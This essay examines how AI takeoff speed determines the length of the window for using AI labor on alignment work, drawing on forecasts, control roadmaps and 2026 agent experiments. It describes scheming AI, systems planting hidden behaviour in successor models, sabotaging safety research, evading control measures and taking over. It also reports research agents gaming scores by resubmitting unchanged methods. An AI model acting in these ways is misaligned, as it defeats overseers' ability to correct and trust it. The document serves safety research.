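# Takeoff speed and the length of the window for using AI labor on safety

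## The window and the quantities that set its length

Several plans for advanced AI depend on AI systems doing part of the safety work. The systems would do alignment research, the study of how to make AI pursue the aims people intend, and they might help governments negotiate and verify agreements about AI. These plans need systems that are capable enough to do this work well but unable to seize power or cause a comparable disaster while doing it. How long developers have such systems depends largely on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capabilities grow from roughly human level in AI research to far beyond it.

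The window is the time between the first AI systems that substantially speed up safety work or coordination and the first that are too dangerous to use for it with the safeguards then available. The capability levels of these systems are the window's opening and closing thresholds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a similar "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AI systems could radically improve our handling of the risk but could not disempower humanity, given the countermeasures against them. The window is the time that AI development spends in such a range.

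People who see the closing threshold coming can try to delay it by slowing or stopping the growth of AI capabilities. One developer can do this alone, or several parties can agree to it. *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project offer as a recommendation, describes the American and Chinese governments holding back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The alternative is handoff, which means giving AI systems virtually all the work of aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. This definition follows *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) by Redwood Research, a group that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy. After a full handoff, people could no longer contain the systems if they turned out to be badly misaligned, so the outcome depends on the systems' aims and competence. Kokotajlo, in *Types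 of Handoff to AIs* (2026), separates handing over trust from handing over decisions. He compares people to a child king with a Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but someone trying to predict whether the kingdom will go to war should study the vizier. In principle, people could hand over decisions and still guard against the AI systems, though Kokotajlo finds that hard to imagine.

### Distance divided by rate

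A simple relation gives the length of the window:

length of window = capability distance between the thresholds ÷ rate of progress across that distance

Estimating the length of the window requires a unit of capability. In his report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, Tom Davidson uses "effective compute", the computing power that goes into training a system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. He starts from how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that could perform all cognitive tasks than one that could perform a fifth of them.

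Suppose, then, that we count distance in doublings of effective compute. The numbers here are invented.

| Case | Distance between thresholds | Time per doubling | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds far apart, slow progress | 8 doublings | 4 months | 32 months |
| Thresholds close together, slow progress | 2 doublings | 4 months | 8 months |
| Thresholds far apart, fast progress | 8 doublings | 1 month | 8 months |

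Both short windows last eight months, but better safeguards would lengthen them by different amounts. Safeguards that raise the closing threshold by two doublings would extend the window with close thresholds to 16 months, but the window with fast progress only to ten. Halving the rate of progress would add eight months to either window. So it matters why a window is short, and we cannot predict its length from takeoff speed alone.

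If the rate of progress varies, the window's length is the sum of the times that the separate steps take. Progress might accelerate once AI systems do the work of improving AI software, and the steps nearest the closing threshold would then go by fastest.

The closing threshold can also move while the window is open. Carlsmith describes a race between two feedback loops. In one, AI labor speeds up the growth of capabilities, and in the other, safe AI labor improves the safeguards, which makes the next, more capable generation safe to employ. The gap then closes at the difference between the two rates. If safeguards in the slowest case of the table gained half a doubling every four months, the gap would close at half the speed and the window would last 64 months. If they gained a full doubling every four months, the gap would not close.

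The distance may not be greater than zero. On what Carlsmith calls the "no sweet spot" view, any AI capable enough to help radically with safety could also disempower humanity, and the dangerous capability might even come first. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects the plan of building an expert AI researcher, having it solve alignment and only then deploying general AI. It does so partly because it predicts no discrete moment when AI reaches expert-level autonomous research and no clear gap in time afterward. This is a good objection to a plan that needs a clearly defined interval, but a weaker objection to the idea of a window without a sharp start or end. The same post also predicts that AI will take an ever-growing part in safety research.

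Treating capability as a single number is a simplification. A critic in the discussion below Carlsmith's essay accepted it for a toy model but was more doubtful about the idea of a "safe" level, because what a company can safely deploy depends on much besides the AI, including how well its people coordinate. Carlsmith replied that he had simplified deliberately. The criticism still matters in practice, because two developers with identical systems can face different thresholds at which the window closes.

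### Calendar time, AI labor and the time before a competitor

"How long is the window?" can mean three things, and people often slide between them.

Calendar time is the simplest measure of the window's length. It matters most for anything that happens at a human or physical pace, such as passing a law or building a data center.

The amount of AI labor available during the window depends on how many systems are at work, how good they are and how fast they run. The speed-up is how many times faster a kind of work goes with AI labor than without it. An eight-month window holds two years of work at the old pace if the speed-up is a constant three, and twenty years if it is thirty. Redwood Research suggests that AI systems about as capable as the top human experts might run more than thirty times faster than people do. The speed-up could still be smaller than that, because experiments need computing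 power, and if people have to check the results before anyone relies on them, their reading speed becomes the limit.

Because the speed-up rises as systems improve, a month near the end of the window provides more AI labor than a month near the beginning. This is one reason to value time during takeoff more than time before it, as *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* does. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive work.) Carlsmith sees the appeal of saving restraint for the sweet spot but doubts that the amount of restraint available is fixed, since practice at slowing down early may make it easier to slow down later.

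The length of the window also depends on when a competitor crosses the closing threshold. In the eight-month window with fast progress, suppose the leading developer is three months ahead of its nearest competitor. The leader stops just short of the threshold in month eight and keeps using the systems it has, while the competitor keeps advancing. If the competitor's safeguards are equally good, it crosses the threshold in month eleven, and the leader gains three months of its most productive AI labor. If its safeguards are worse, so that its own threshold is two doublings lower, it crosses in month nine and the leader gains one month.

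Some planners assume leads of about this size. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a rough draft by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, assumes that rivals will overtake a responsible leading company within one to twelve months if it stops, and describes what that company should do. Even if the company's own window were long, rivals could overtake it before the window closed.

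### Milestones that stand in for the thresholds

Forecasters usually estimate when AI will reach milestones that are easier to define than the two thresholds. An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that can replace all the human coders of a leading AI project. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of AI research and development, so the project no longer needs human researchers. Besides coding, this requires research taste, which is the ability to choose promising directions and learn the right lessons from experiments. Superintelligence (ASI) is an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

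These milestones only approximate the thresholds. AI might speed up some safety work well before it can replace every coder, or it might write excellent code but still be poor at the conceptual parts of alignment research. The closing threshold depends on safeguards, which the definitions of AC, SAR and ASI do not include. The interval from AC to ASI can therefore be longer or shorter than the window.

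The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of milestones. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives about a 50% chance that AI goes from performing 20% of the world economy's cognitive tasks to all of them in under three years. When he counts only the tasks in AI research and development, the chance falls to about 30%. He expects automation to reach AI research first, so by the time AI can perform 20% of the wider economy's tasks, it would already be further along in speeding up its own development.

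The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. The length of the window depends on capabilities takeoff speed, though much of the older debate measured takeoff by impact.

### The dispute over takeoff speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long been the best-known advocate of fast takeoff. *Foom & Doom 1* describes the typical scenario, in which a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The economist Robin Hanson argued for a more gradual takeoff. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took over the case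 for gradual takeoff, though he still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

*Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano's main statement on the subject, defines slow takeoff as the world economy doubling over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval. His basic argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact. The worse version would therefore come first and transform the world before the better one arrives. He thinks this reasoning has a good historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

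The best counterargument Christiano knew of was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees, where a modest change in the brain produced an enormous change in what the species could do. He answers that developers will select AI systems for usefulness and the ability to make scientific progress, whereas evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for either, so the usefulness of AI should grow more smoothly.

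In a written exchange with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky accepts that slightly worse systems will come before a powerful AI but denies that they must have nearly as much effect. He cites humans as evidence that a small addition to a design can open up many domains at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He adds that an AI that improves its own design could quickly close the remaining gap in capability. He also argues that the environment has thresholds. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean has reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

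He also doubts that economic output is a reliable sign of what is coming. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day barely speeds up its release when approval takes most of the time, so output could stay on trend until the world abruptly ends.

The length of the window depends mainly on whether a system slightly below the closing threshold can do a great deal of useful work. If Christiano is right, the thresholds are far apart, but if Yudkowsky is right, they may be close together and AI may cross the gap quickly, both of which would shorten the window. Yudkowsky's argument about vaccines applies less to safety research inside an AI company than to the economy at large, because that research does not have to wait for a regulator and could speed up a great deal while world output barely moved. The argument still applies to international coordination.

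Takeoff speed also determines what people will know when the window opens, as AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...* (2022). In a fast takeoff, the risk of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022, and most alignment research is done by people who want to prevent catastrophe. In a slow takeoff, many of the problems appear first in weaker systems that don't threaten anyone's survival, and ordinary industrial researchers work on them because their products need it. Early safety researchers then have to predict which problems industry will neglect. Shlegeris, for example, had come to think that developers would anyway implement simple versions of some well-known alignment proposals, such as using current AI systems to help evaluate new ones.

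An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French organisation, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Developers can now patch a jailbreak in the next version of the model. In a fast takeoff they might have to fix every such weakness beforehand, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before the patch was ready. If Shlegeris is right, a slow takeoff makes the window longer and also lets developers enter it with methods they have already tried on real failures.

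### Why "continuous" does not mean "slow"

The speed of a takeoff and its continuity are separate properties, though many readers take Christiano's "slow takeoff" to mean a takeoff without jumps. Progress is continuous if capabilities pass through every intermediate level, whether that takes a decade or a week. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is too steep to ski down safely even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same point with economic history. World output over the past 10,000 years fits a single hyperbolic curve, on which the growth rate keeps rising, yet on the scale of millennia the industrial revolution looks sudden.

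Raemon, who prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff, argues in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff may bring superintelligence sooner. In a smooth takeoff, useful AI helps develop better AI from early on, whereas in a sharp one developers do not seriously apply AI to AI research until near the end. This argument is mainly about when superintelligence arrives. But if AI is useful earlier, it also reaches the threshold that opens the window earlier, so a smooth takeoff can end sooner and still contain a longer window.

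If progress is continuous and the thresholds lie apart, there will be a window in which systems are useful and not yet too dangerous. But that window may be too short to be of practical use. Yudkowsky points out that there was an almost critical nuclear pile before the first one went critical in Chicago, but it existed only one hour earlier.

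## Which capabilities open the window and which close it

Whether developers have an hour or several years depends first on where the two thresholds lie. In their AI 2040 alignment roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen set the opening threshold at a threefold acceleration of AI research labor, meaning that an AI company's researchers get through their work as if each of them worked three times as fast. A system also qualifies if it can do virtually all of the job that a fairly senior research engineer at the company did in early 2025. Tripling the labor does not triple the progress, because research also requires computing power for experiments and good judgment about which ones to run.

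According to the roadmap, AI systems below the marker are too weak to pose major existential risks directly or to transform safety research. Around the marker, they become very useful, and scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own aim while appearing to cooperate, becomes a serious concern. Developers need safeguards from the first day of the window because systems become helpful and dangerous at about the same level of capability.

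The marker concerns AI research as a whole, and safety research may lag behind it. One estimate in the roadmap sets the speed-up of safety work equal to the speed-up of AI research labor raised to the power 0.6. At the marker, where AI research labor is three times faster, safety work would be only about 1.9 times faster (3^0.6). For safety work to be three times faster, AI research labor would have to be about 6.2 times faster. The exponent is a guess, but if safety research does lag in this way, a company could pass the marker and still have to wait for the help it was counting on.

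### Why safety work may speed up later

AI companies can usually tell whether capabilities research has worked. They train a model, run it on a benchmark, change the training and try again. Safety researchers can't test the question they care about most this way, because the direct test would be to deploy a dangerous system and see whether it did harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains that safety researchers have to use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how far the results apply to the system they intend to deploy.

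Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, call such a judgment a "fuzzy" task because it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check, such as judging whether a photograph contains a bus. But on tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong, developers who train an AI on human approval teach it to make the mistakes that people miss.

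Combining evidence is one of these tasks. Suppose three safety studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%, but if they all rest on one doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 10%. AI systems that share weights and training data will probably produce studies with more correlated errors than a varied group of people would, and they will produce a great many studies.

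In most sciences, later work exposes this kind of mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, and the idea was abandoned only after experiments and the theory of relativity undermined it. Alignment researchers may not get the same chance to correct themselves, since an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. A sharp rise in the output of safety research would be weak evidence that the window had opened, because output could go up tenfold while reliable knowledge barely grew, and readers might be unable to tell.

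*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026) forecasts which areas of AI research will first reach a 10x speed-up in progress. The forecaster scored five safety areas and five capabilities areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier or harder to speed up. The quality of feedback and the extent to which labor, rather than computing power, limits progress had the highest weights (2.5 each), followed by reliance on engineering rather than new insight (1.5), task length (1), commercial incentive (0.5), the risk of sabotage by scheming systems (0.4) and the amount of available data (0.2). The forecaster's own judgments made up five-eighths of each score, and ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT made up the rest.

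| Research area | Kind | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act on its own) | Capabilities | 7.35 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capabilities | 7.09 |
| Data generation | Capabilities | 6.22 |
| Post-training methods | Capabilities | 6.21 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | Safety | 5.93 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned system can do) | Safety | 5.78 |
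| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | Safety | 5.53 |
| Pre-training algorithms | Capabilities | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check) | Safety | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 4.04 |

The capabilities areas average 6.45 and the safety areas average 5.21. Four of the five capabilities areas rank above every safety area. Pre-training algorithms are the exception, because computing power heavily limits progress on them.

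Capabilities research scores far higher than safety research on feedback, but safety research scores far higher on labor, since extra labor would help it more. With the forecast's weights, these two differences nearly cancel, so most of the gap between the average scores comes from insight, sabotage and commercial incentive. If we drop feedback from the model, the averages are almost level, at 6.02 for capabilities and 5.94 for safety. We would have to more than double the weight on labor to make them level that way.

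The forecaster spent about a week on the question and warns that the weights are very uncertain. The model also leaves out human bottlenecks, and a single advance in AI might speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time. We can't convert the scores into dates either, so a gap of 1.24 points could mean safety research lags by weeks or by years. The forecast therefore gives some support to a particular order of events, but very little information about how much of the window developers would lose to the lag.

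A critic commenting on the forecast argued that capabilities research will lose part of its advantage because capability will become slower to measure. Once a system does well on most week-long tasks, a simple test of it takes a very long time, so researchers have to look for quicker proxies. The critic made exceptions for efficiency work, which holds capability constant, and for pre-training, where researchers already have a good quick measure. The critic thought much safety research could keep using short tasks. If that is right, safety work could catch up as the window goes on.

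### What AI systems have done so far

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, for very different kinds of research.

The more successful study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), tested whether AI agents could invent training methods that correct known faults in language models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each fault, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a method, write it up before seeing any results, and use it to train a small model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program then scored the trained model and posted the result where the other agents could build on it. The rules barred the agents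 from using benchmark data or copying the behavior of a stronger model.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by improving on one test alone. For each of three to five benchmarks, the program calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. A method that closed 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 25% on another would score 40% on the pair, but a method that closed none of the gap on at least one benchmark would score zero overall. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

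The best methods beat the untrained model on all ten faults, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and held up in nearly all the tests with Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke misbehavior over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours to develop them. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Agents that started from a human idea did about as well as those that chose their own direction. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. However, the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it was partly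 due to luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and it doesn't show how much faster a safety team would work with such agents.

A smaller trial came closer to what plans for the window need, a system that can help align its successor. The slightly less capable Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, it brought the model's alignment score in a Petri audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72%. Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the audit score, so the comparison probably overstates how well it aligned the model.

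All of this work relied on an existing way to measure the fault. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find methods that generalized, and a fault that nobody has noticed has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues also worry that more serious faults may appear only when systems work on their own for days. Experiments on such faults would be slow, so alignment could fall behind capabilities. The forecast's critic expects nearly the opposite. Both could be partly right, since safety research includes short tests of monitoring as well as long studies of how agents behave.

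Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied research that has no ready-made score. They gave agents running on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question concerned the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked for a way to detect shifts in the data given to a model for tables. Neither project was alignment research in the strict sense, although researchers at the UK AI Security Institute worked on the personas paper.

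Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering except for fixing one software bug, which the experimenters did. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the human graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with ideas similar to the human researchers' first ideas, but gave them up after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, without rethinking the project. Both agents spent less than half of their money for model use.

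Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, though that agent used its whole budget in just over two days. Two questions are still a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models, so the result may soon change.

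The setup's reviewing agent never accepted a draft, which suggests a way agents might overcome this weakness. If such reviewers can recognize good research, developers could use their verdicts to train agents. But none of the drafts was good, so the reviewer might have rejected good ones too.

The same model did well when people had already turned the problem into a score, but badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. The window probably opens at different times for different parts of safety research. By mid-2026, AI agents could already do useful work on known, measurable faults, but there is much less evidence that they could choose the right problems or judge whether a system was safe to deploy. If those two tasks make up most of the remaining difficulty, the window had not yet opened for the most important work.

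### How a slow start wastes the early window

For a capable model to produce good safety research, people have to build the software it works in and write the tests it works against and the instructions it follows. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from their setup for sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. Removing the shared forum lowered it by about six percentage points. The model was the same throughout, but each comparison rests on a single run, so the sizes of these drops are only suggestive.

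Suppose the window lasts eight months, and a well-prepared team works at twice its old pace for the first four months and six times its old pace for the last four. It completes as much work as it would have done in 32 months at the old pace. A team that starts late, because it needs the first four months to get its tools working and carries on at the old pace meanwhile, completes 28 months' worth, four fewer.

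The indirect loss is larger than the direct loss of an eighth of the work, which looks tolerable on its own. Some of the lost early work would have gone into safeguards that make later systems safe to use. Without those safeguards, the team might have to stop a month sooner and lose another six months of work.

Much of the preparation can start before better models arrive. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends building research pipelines now, so that researchers can plug in new models as they are released. It also suggests making more safety problems measurable, writing detailed research proposals for AI systems to carry out, and publishing notes on failed experiments so that those systems can learn from them. A company could also let its safety researchers use each new model for a month before its capabilities researchers do. The paper acknowledges that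 several of these measures could speed up capabilities research too. Giving safety researchers early access would do so less than publishing a general tool for automating research.

### Why the closing threshold moves

A system becomes too dangerous to use when the risk of using it exceeds what the developer will accept. In simplified form:

risk of disaster = chance that the system tries to cause one × chance that it succeeds, given the safeguards

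Greater capability raises the chance that an AI system would succeed if it tried to cause a disaster. Better safeguards lower that chance, and better alignment makes an attempt less likely. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% risk of disaster. If there is a 20% chance that the system would try, safeguards must keep its chance of success to 5% or less. If alignment work cuts the chance of an attempt to 4%, the developer can accept a 25% chance of success. This raises the capability level at which the window closes, even with the same safeguards.

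In practice the developer knows neither probability and has to act on estimates. The undetected errors that Bowkis and colleagues describe would therefore affect both ends of the window. They could make AI labor seem more useful than it is and lead the developer to keep using systems after the real threshold had passed.

AI control includes monitoring, access restrictions and other measures that aim to prevent harm even if a system is misaligned. The roadmap expects these measures to reach a limit either because the system becomes able to get around them or because they become so burdensome that the remaining work is no longer worth it. In the second case, the window could close while the safeguards still worked. The roadmap tentatively places this limit above Min-H, the lowest capability at which handoff could work.

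The threshold also depends on the work the AI is doing. In the roadmap, the most serious threat before handoff is that a misaligned system plants hidden behavior in the models it helps to train, and the second is that it sabotages safety research. A system doing safety research may be well placed to do both without escaping from the company's computers. Using AI to build the company's security systems is even riskier, because those systems have to contain the AI.

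Work that a fixed test can score is safer to delegate to AI. Even on such work, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. They found no cheating in the methods they reported, but they add that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. AI labor therefore becomes useful earliest, and probably stays safe longest, on the tasks that people can check most easily. On hard-to-check tasks, the point at which a system becomes useful is closer to the point at which it becomes dangerous, and it might become dangerous first.

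Research agents like those Chen and colleagues built need tools to write code, train models and search the web. A developer that cut its most capable model off from these tools would lose most of the work that makes the window valuable, though it could still use its less capable models. A developer unwilling to risk even harms well short of catastrophe will reach the closing threshold earlier, but may be able to use the same model again once its safeguards improve.

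### Whether the window is empty

Joe Rogero defends a version of the "no sweet spot" view against a thought experiment by Greenblatt. Greenblatt imagined AI systems that outperform the top human experts in AI research, safety research, philosophy and most other computer-based research. Rogero points out that systems this good, running fast and in large numbers, might already be able to take over.

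Rogero also expects these systems to understand their own motives. Human instructions often conflict, so a system that follows them well must be good at weighing competing aims, and it could apply the same skill to its own. It would also spend the equivalent of years studying what drives AI systems. If its aims differed from those of its developers, it would very likely find out, and it would then have a reason to rebel instead of helping. Rogero doubts that weaker systems could make meaningful progress on alignment. Even if a suitable range of capability existed, he thinks developers could not hit it reliably with current tools and competition would push them straight past it.

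Greenblatt concedes that systems too weak to rebel could not take over safety work completely, since a system that people deferred to on all of that work would almost by definition be able to seize power. But he argues that a good deal of useful labor falls short of full automation, and that developers can get it from systems they still control. They could use that labor to align the first systems that are good enough for handoff. These would need to pursue the intended aims robustly when people deferred to them on safety research, which is a more modest goal than giving them a complete and permanent grasp of human values. Weaker systems might also help people buy time.

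Rogero answers that nobody knows how to give any AI specific aims, whether weak or powerful. He suspects that researchers who understood a weak system well enough to align it thoroughly would already understand most of what they needed to align a superintelligence. Greenblatt thinks a system only slightly better than human experts may be much easier to align than one vastly better. He also thinks systems at the lower level are reasonably likely not to scheme against people, even without a special effort to prevent it.

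Rogero has a strong argument against leaving all safety research to misaligned systems in the hope that they are too weak to rebel. His argument doesn't rule out a window, because the window opens when AI substantially speeds up safety work, well before AI can do all of it. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents found useful training methods with a model that failed at open-ended research and is very unlikely to be capable of taking over the world. Rogero could fairly reply that better scores on sycophancy tests do little to solve the problem he has in mind, which is how to give a powerful system the right aims.

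Greenblatt's reply shows that AI systems too weak to rebel could still do useful labor, but not that there would be enough of it or that it would be the right kind. If alignment consists mainly of many problems that people can define and test, a large amount of controlled labor could make substantial progress. If it depends on a few deep insights, the systems that could supply them may also be too dangerous to use. Rogero's warning that developers would overshoot the safe range applies in either case, and it becomes more serious if AI systems speed up the research that moves them through that range.

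## How a software-only feedback loop shortens the window

AI systems can speed up AI research without any new chips. They can improve the algorithms that train models, the data that models learn from and the tools that let models act on their own. A company can use each improvement almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. For this reason, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the feedback loop that runs through software alone, with no growth in the stock of chips.

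### Once round the loop

Suppose a company has AI systems that can do all of its research, and they find a way to improve AI software. With the improvement, the same chips can run more systems, faster ones, or more capable ones. This gives the company more research labor, which should bring the next improvement sooner. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next one also takes more work. Progress accelerates if research labor grows faster than the amount of work each new improvement takes.

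The company could start with far more labor than the thousands of people such companies now employ. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained it can run a great many copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI does expert-level research at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could supply the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

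AI systems that match experts may need much more compute to run at first. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson discuss this possibility in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. The first such systems might have to compute for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until the software became more efficient.

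Forethought illustrates the loop with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips run two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, just over 1.1 months and so on. Taken literally, this second series reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Real software must have some limit, so the loop would weaken before then, but nobody knows how far that limit is above the efficiency of the first automated researchers.

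### The condition for acceleration

A short equation from the economics of innovation describes this contest. Let S be software efficiency, the amount of research labor that a given stock of chips can supply, and let R be the research input, the labor that goes into improving software:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labor speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the labor doubles the pace, but λ is probably below 1 because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

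While people do the research, R depends on hiring. After full automation on fixed chips, R is proportional to S, because the AI systems are the researchers. The equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

Every gain in S raises the growth rate if λ is greater than β, and lowers it if λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to software research, and progress accelerates if r is greater than 1.

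We can estimate r before anyone has automated research. If software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, the extra labor must exactly offset the extra difficulty. Then r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how sharply it does so also depends on λ. The doubling ratio, b, is the length of one doubling divided by the length of the doubling before it. From the equation for full automation:

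b = 2^(β−λ) = 2^(λ(1/r − 1))

At λ = 1, an r of 3 makes each doubling take 63% as long as the last, and an r of 0.7 makes it take 35% longer. A smaller λ brings b closer to 1, so at λ = 0.3, an r of 3 would only shorten each doubling to 87% of the last.

Software progress slows over time if r is below 1, but it can still be very fast. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. An r below 1 therefore wouldn't be enough to show that the window is long.

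### What past progress suggests about r

Forethought relies most on evidence from image recognition. Epoch, a research group that measures trends in AI, compared how fast image-recognition systems became more efficient to train with how fast the number of researchers grew. From 2012 to 2022, training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4.

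Epoch's central estimates of r for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought's rougher calculation for algorithms in general suggests an r of about 4, because the median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year while the number of American programmers grew by about 7% a year.

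Eth and Davidson then raise these estimates of r, because better training methods combine with other gains, such as tools that help a finished model do more, and because better software gives AI new abilities that efficiency measures miss. Each adjustment could be as large as a factor of two, which brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments and researchers in a software-only loop would not.

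This final range extends as far below 1 as above it in ratio terms. The adjustments are also judgment calls, and each is large enough to turn acceleration into slowdown or the reverse. Forethought concludes that an explosion is reasonably likely but that nobody can be confident either way, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

Chan and colleagues report newer central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held progress back, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. These estimates are not independent confirmation, because they again come from Epoch's analysis of a small body of historical data, and Eth and Davidson co-wrote the paper.

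### How far the loop could go

Even with r above 1, the loop might reach the limits of software before it had achieved much. In August 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated how much progress it would produce. They kept the stock of chips fixed and drew three main inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
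| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in tenfold gains in efficiency | 6 | 11 | 16 |

The initial speed-up comes from replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Labor grows 900-fold, but its returns diminish steeply. In the median case, doubling the labor makes progress only about 23% faster, so a 900-fold increase makes it nearly eight times faster. The median estimate of eight is deliberately cautious, since most of the other methods used, including surveys of AI researchers, gave higher figures.

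They estimate the distance to the limits by comparing AI with human learning. They guess that training the first such systems will take between a hundred and a million times as much computation as a person's lifetime of learning, and they allow for learning that is 10,000 to 10 billion times more efficient than a human's. In the simulation, r falls as software approaches its limits, and progress slows once r drops below 1.

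Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The chances of compressing the same amounts into four months or less are about 40% and 10%. They measure a year of progress by the recent pace of chips and software combined. Because they credit software with half of that progress, the loop would need six years' worth of software improvements to produce three years of progress.

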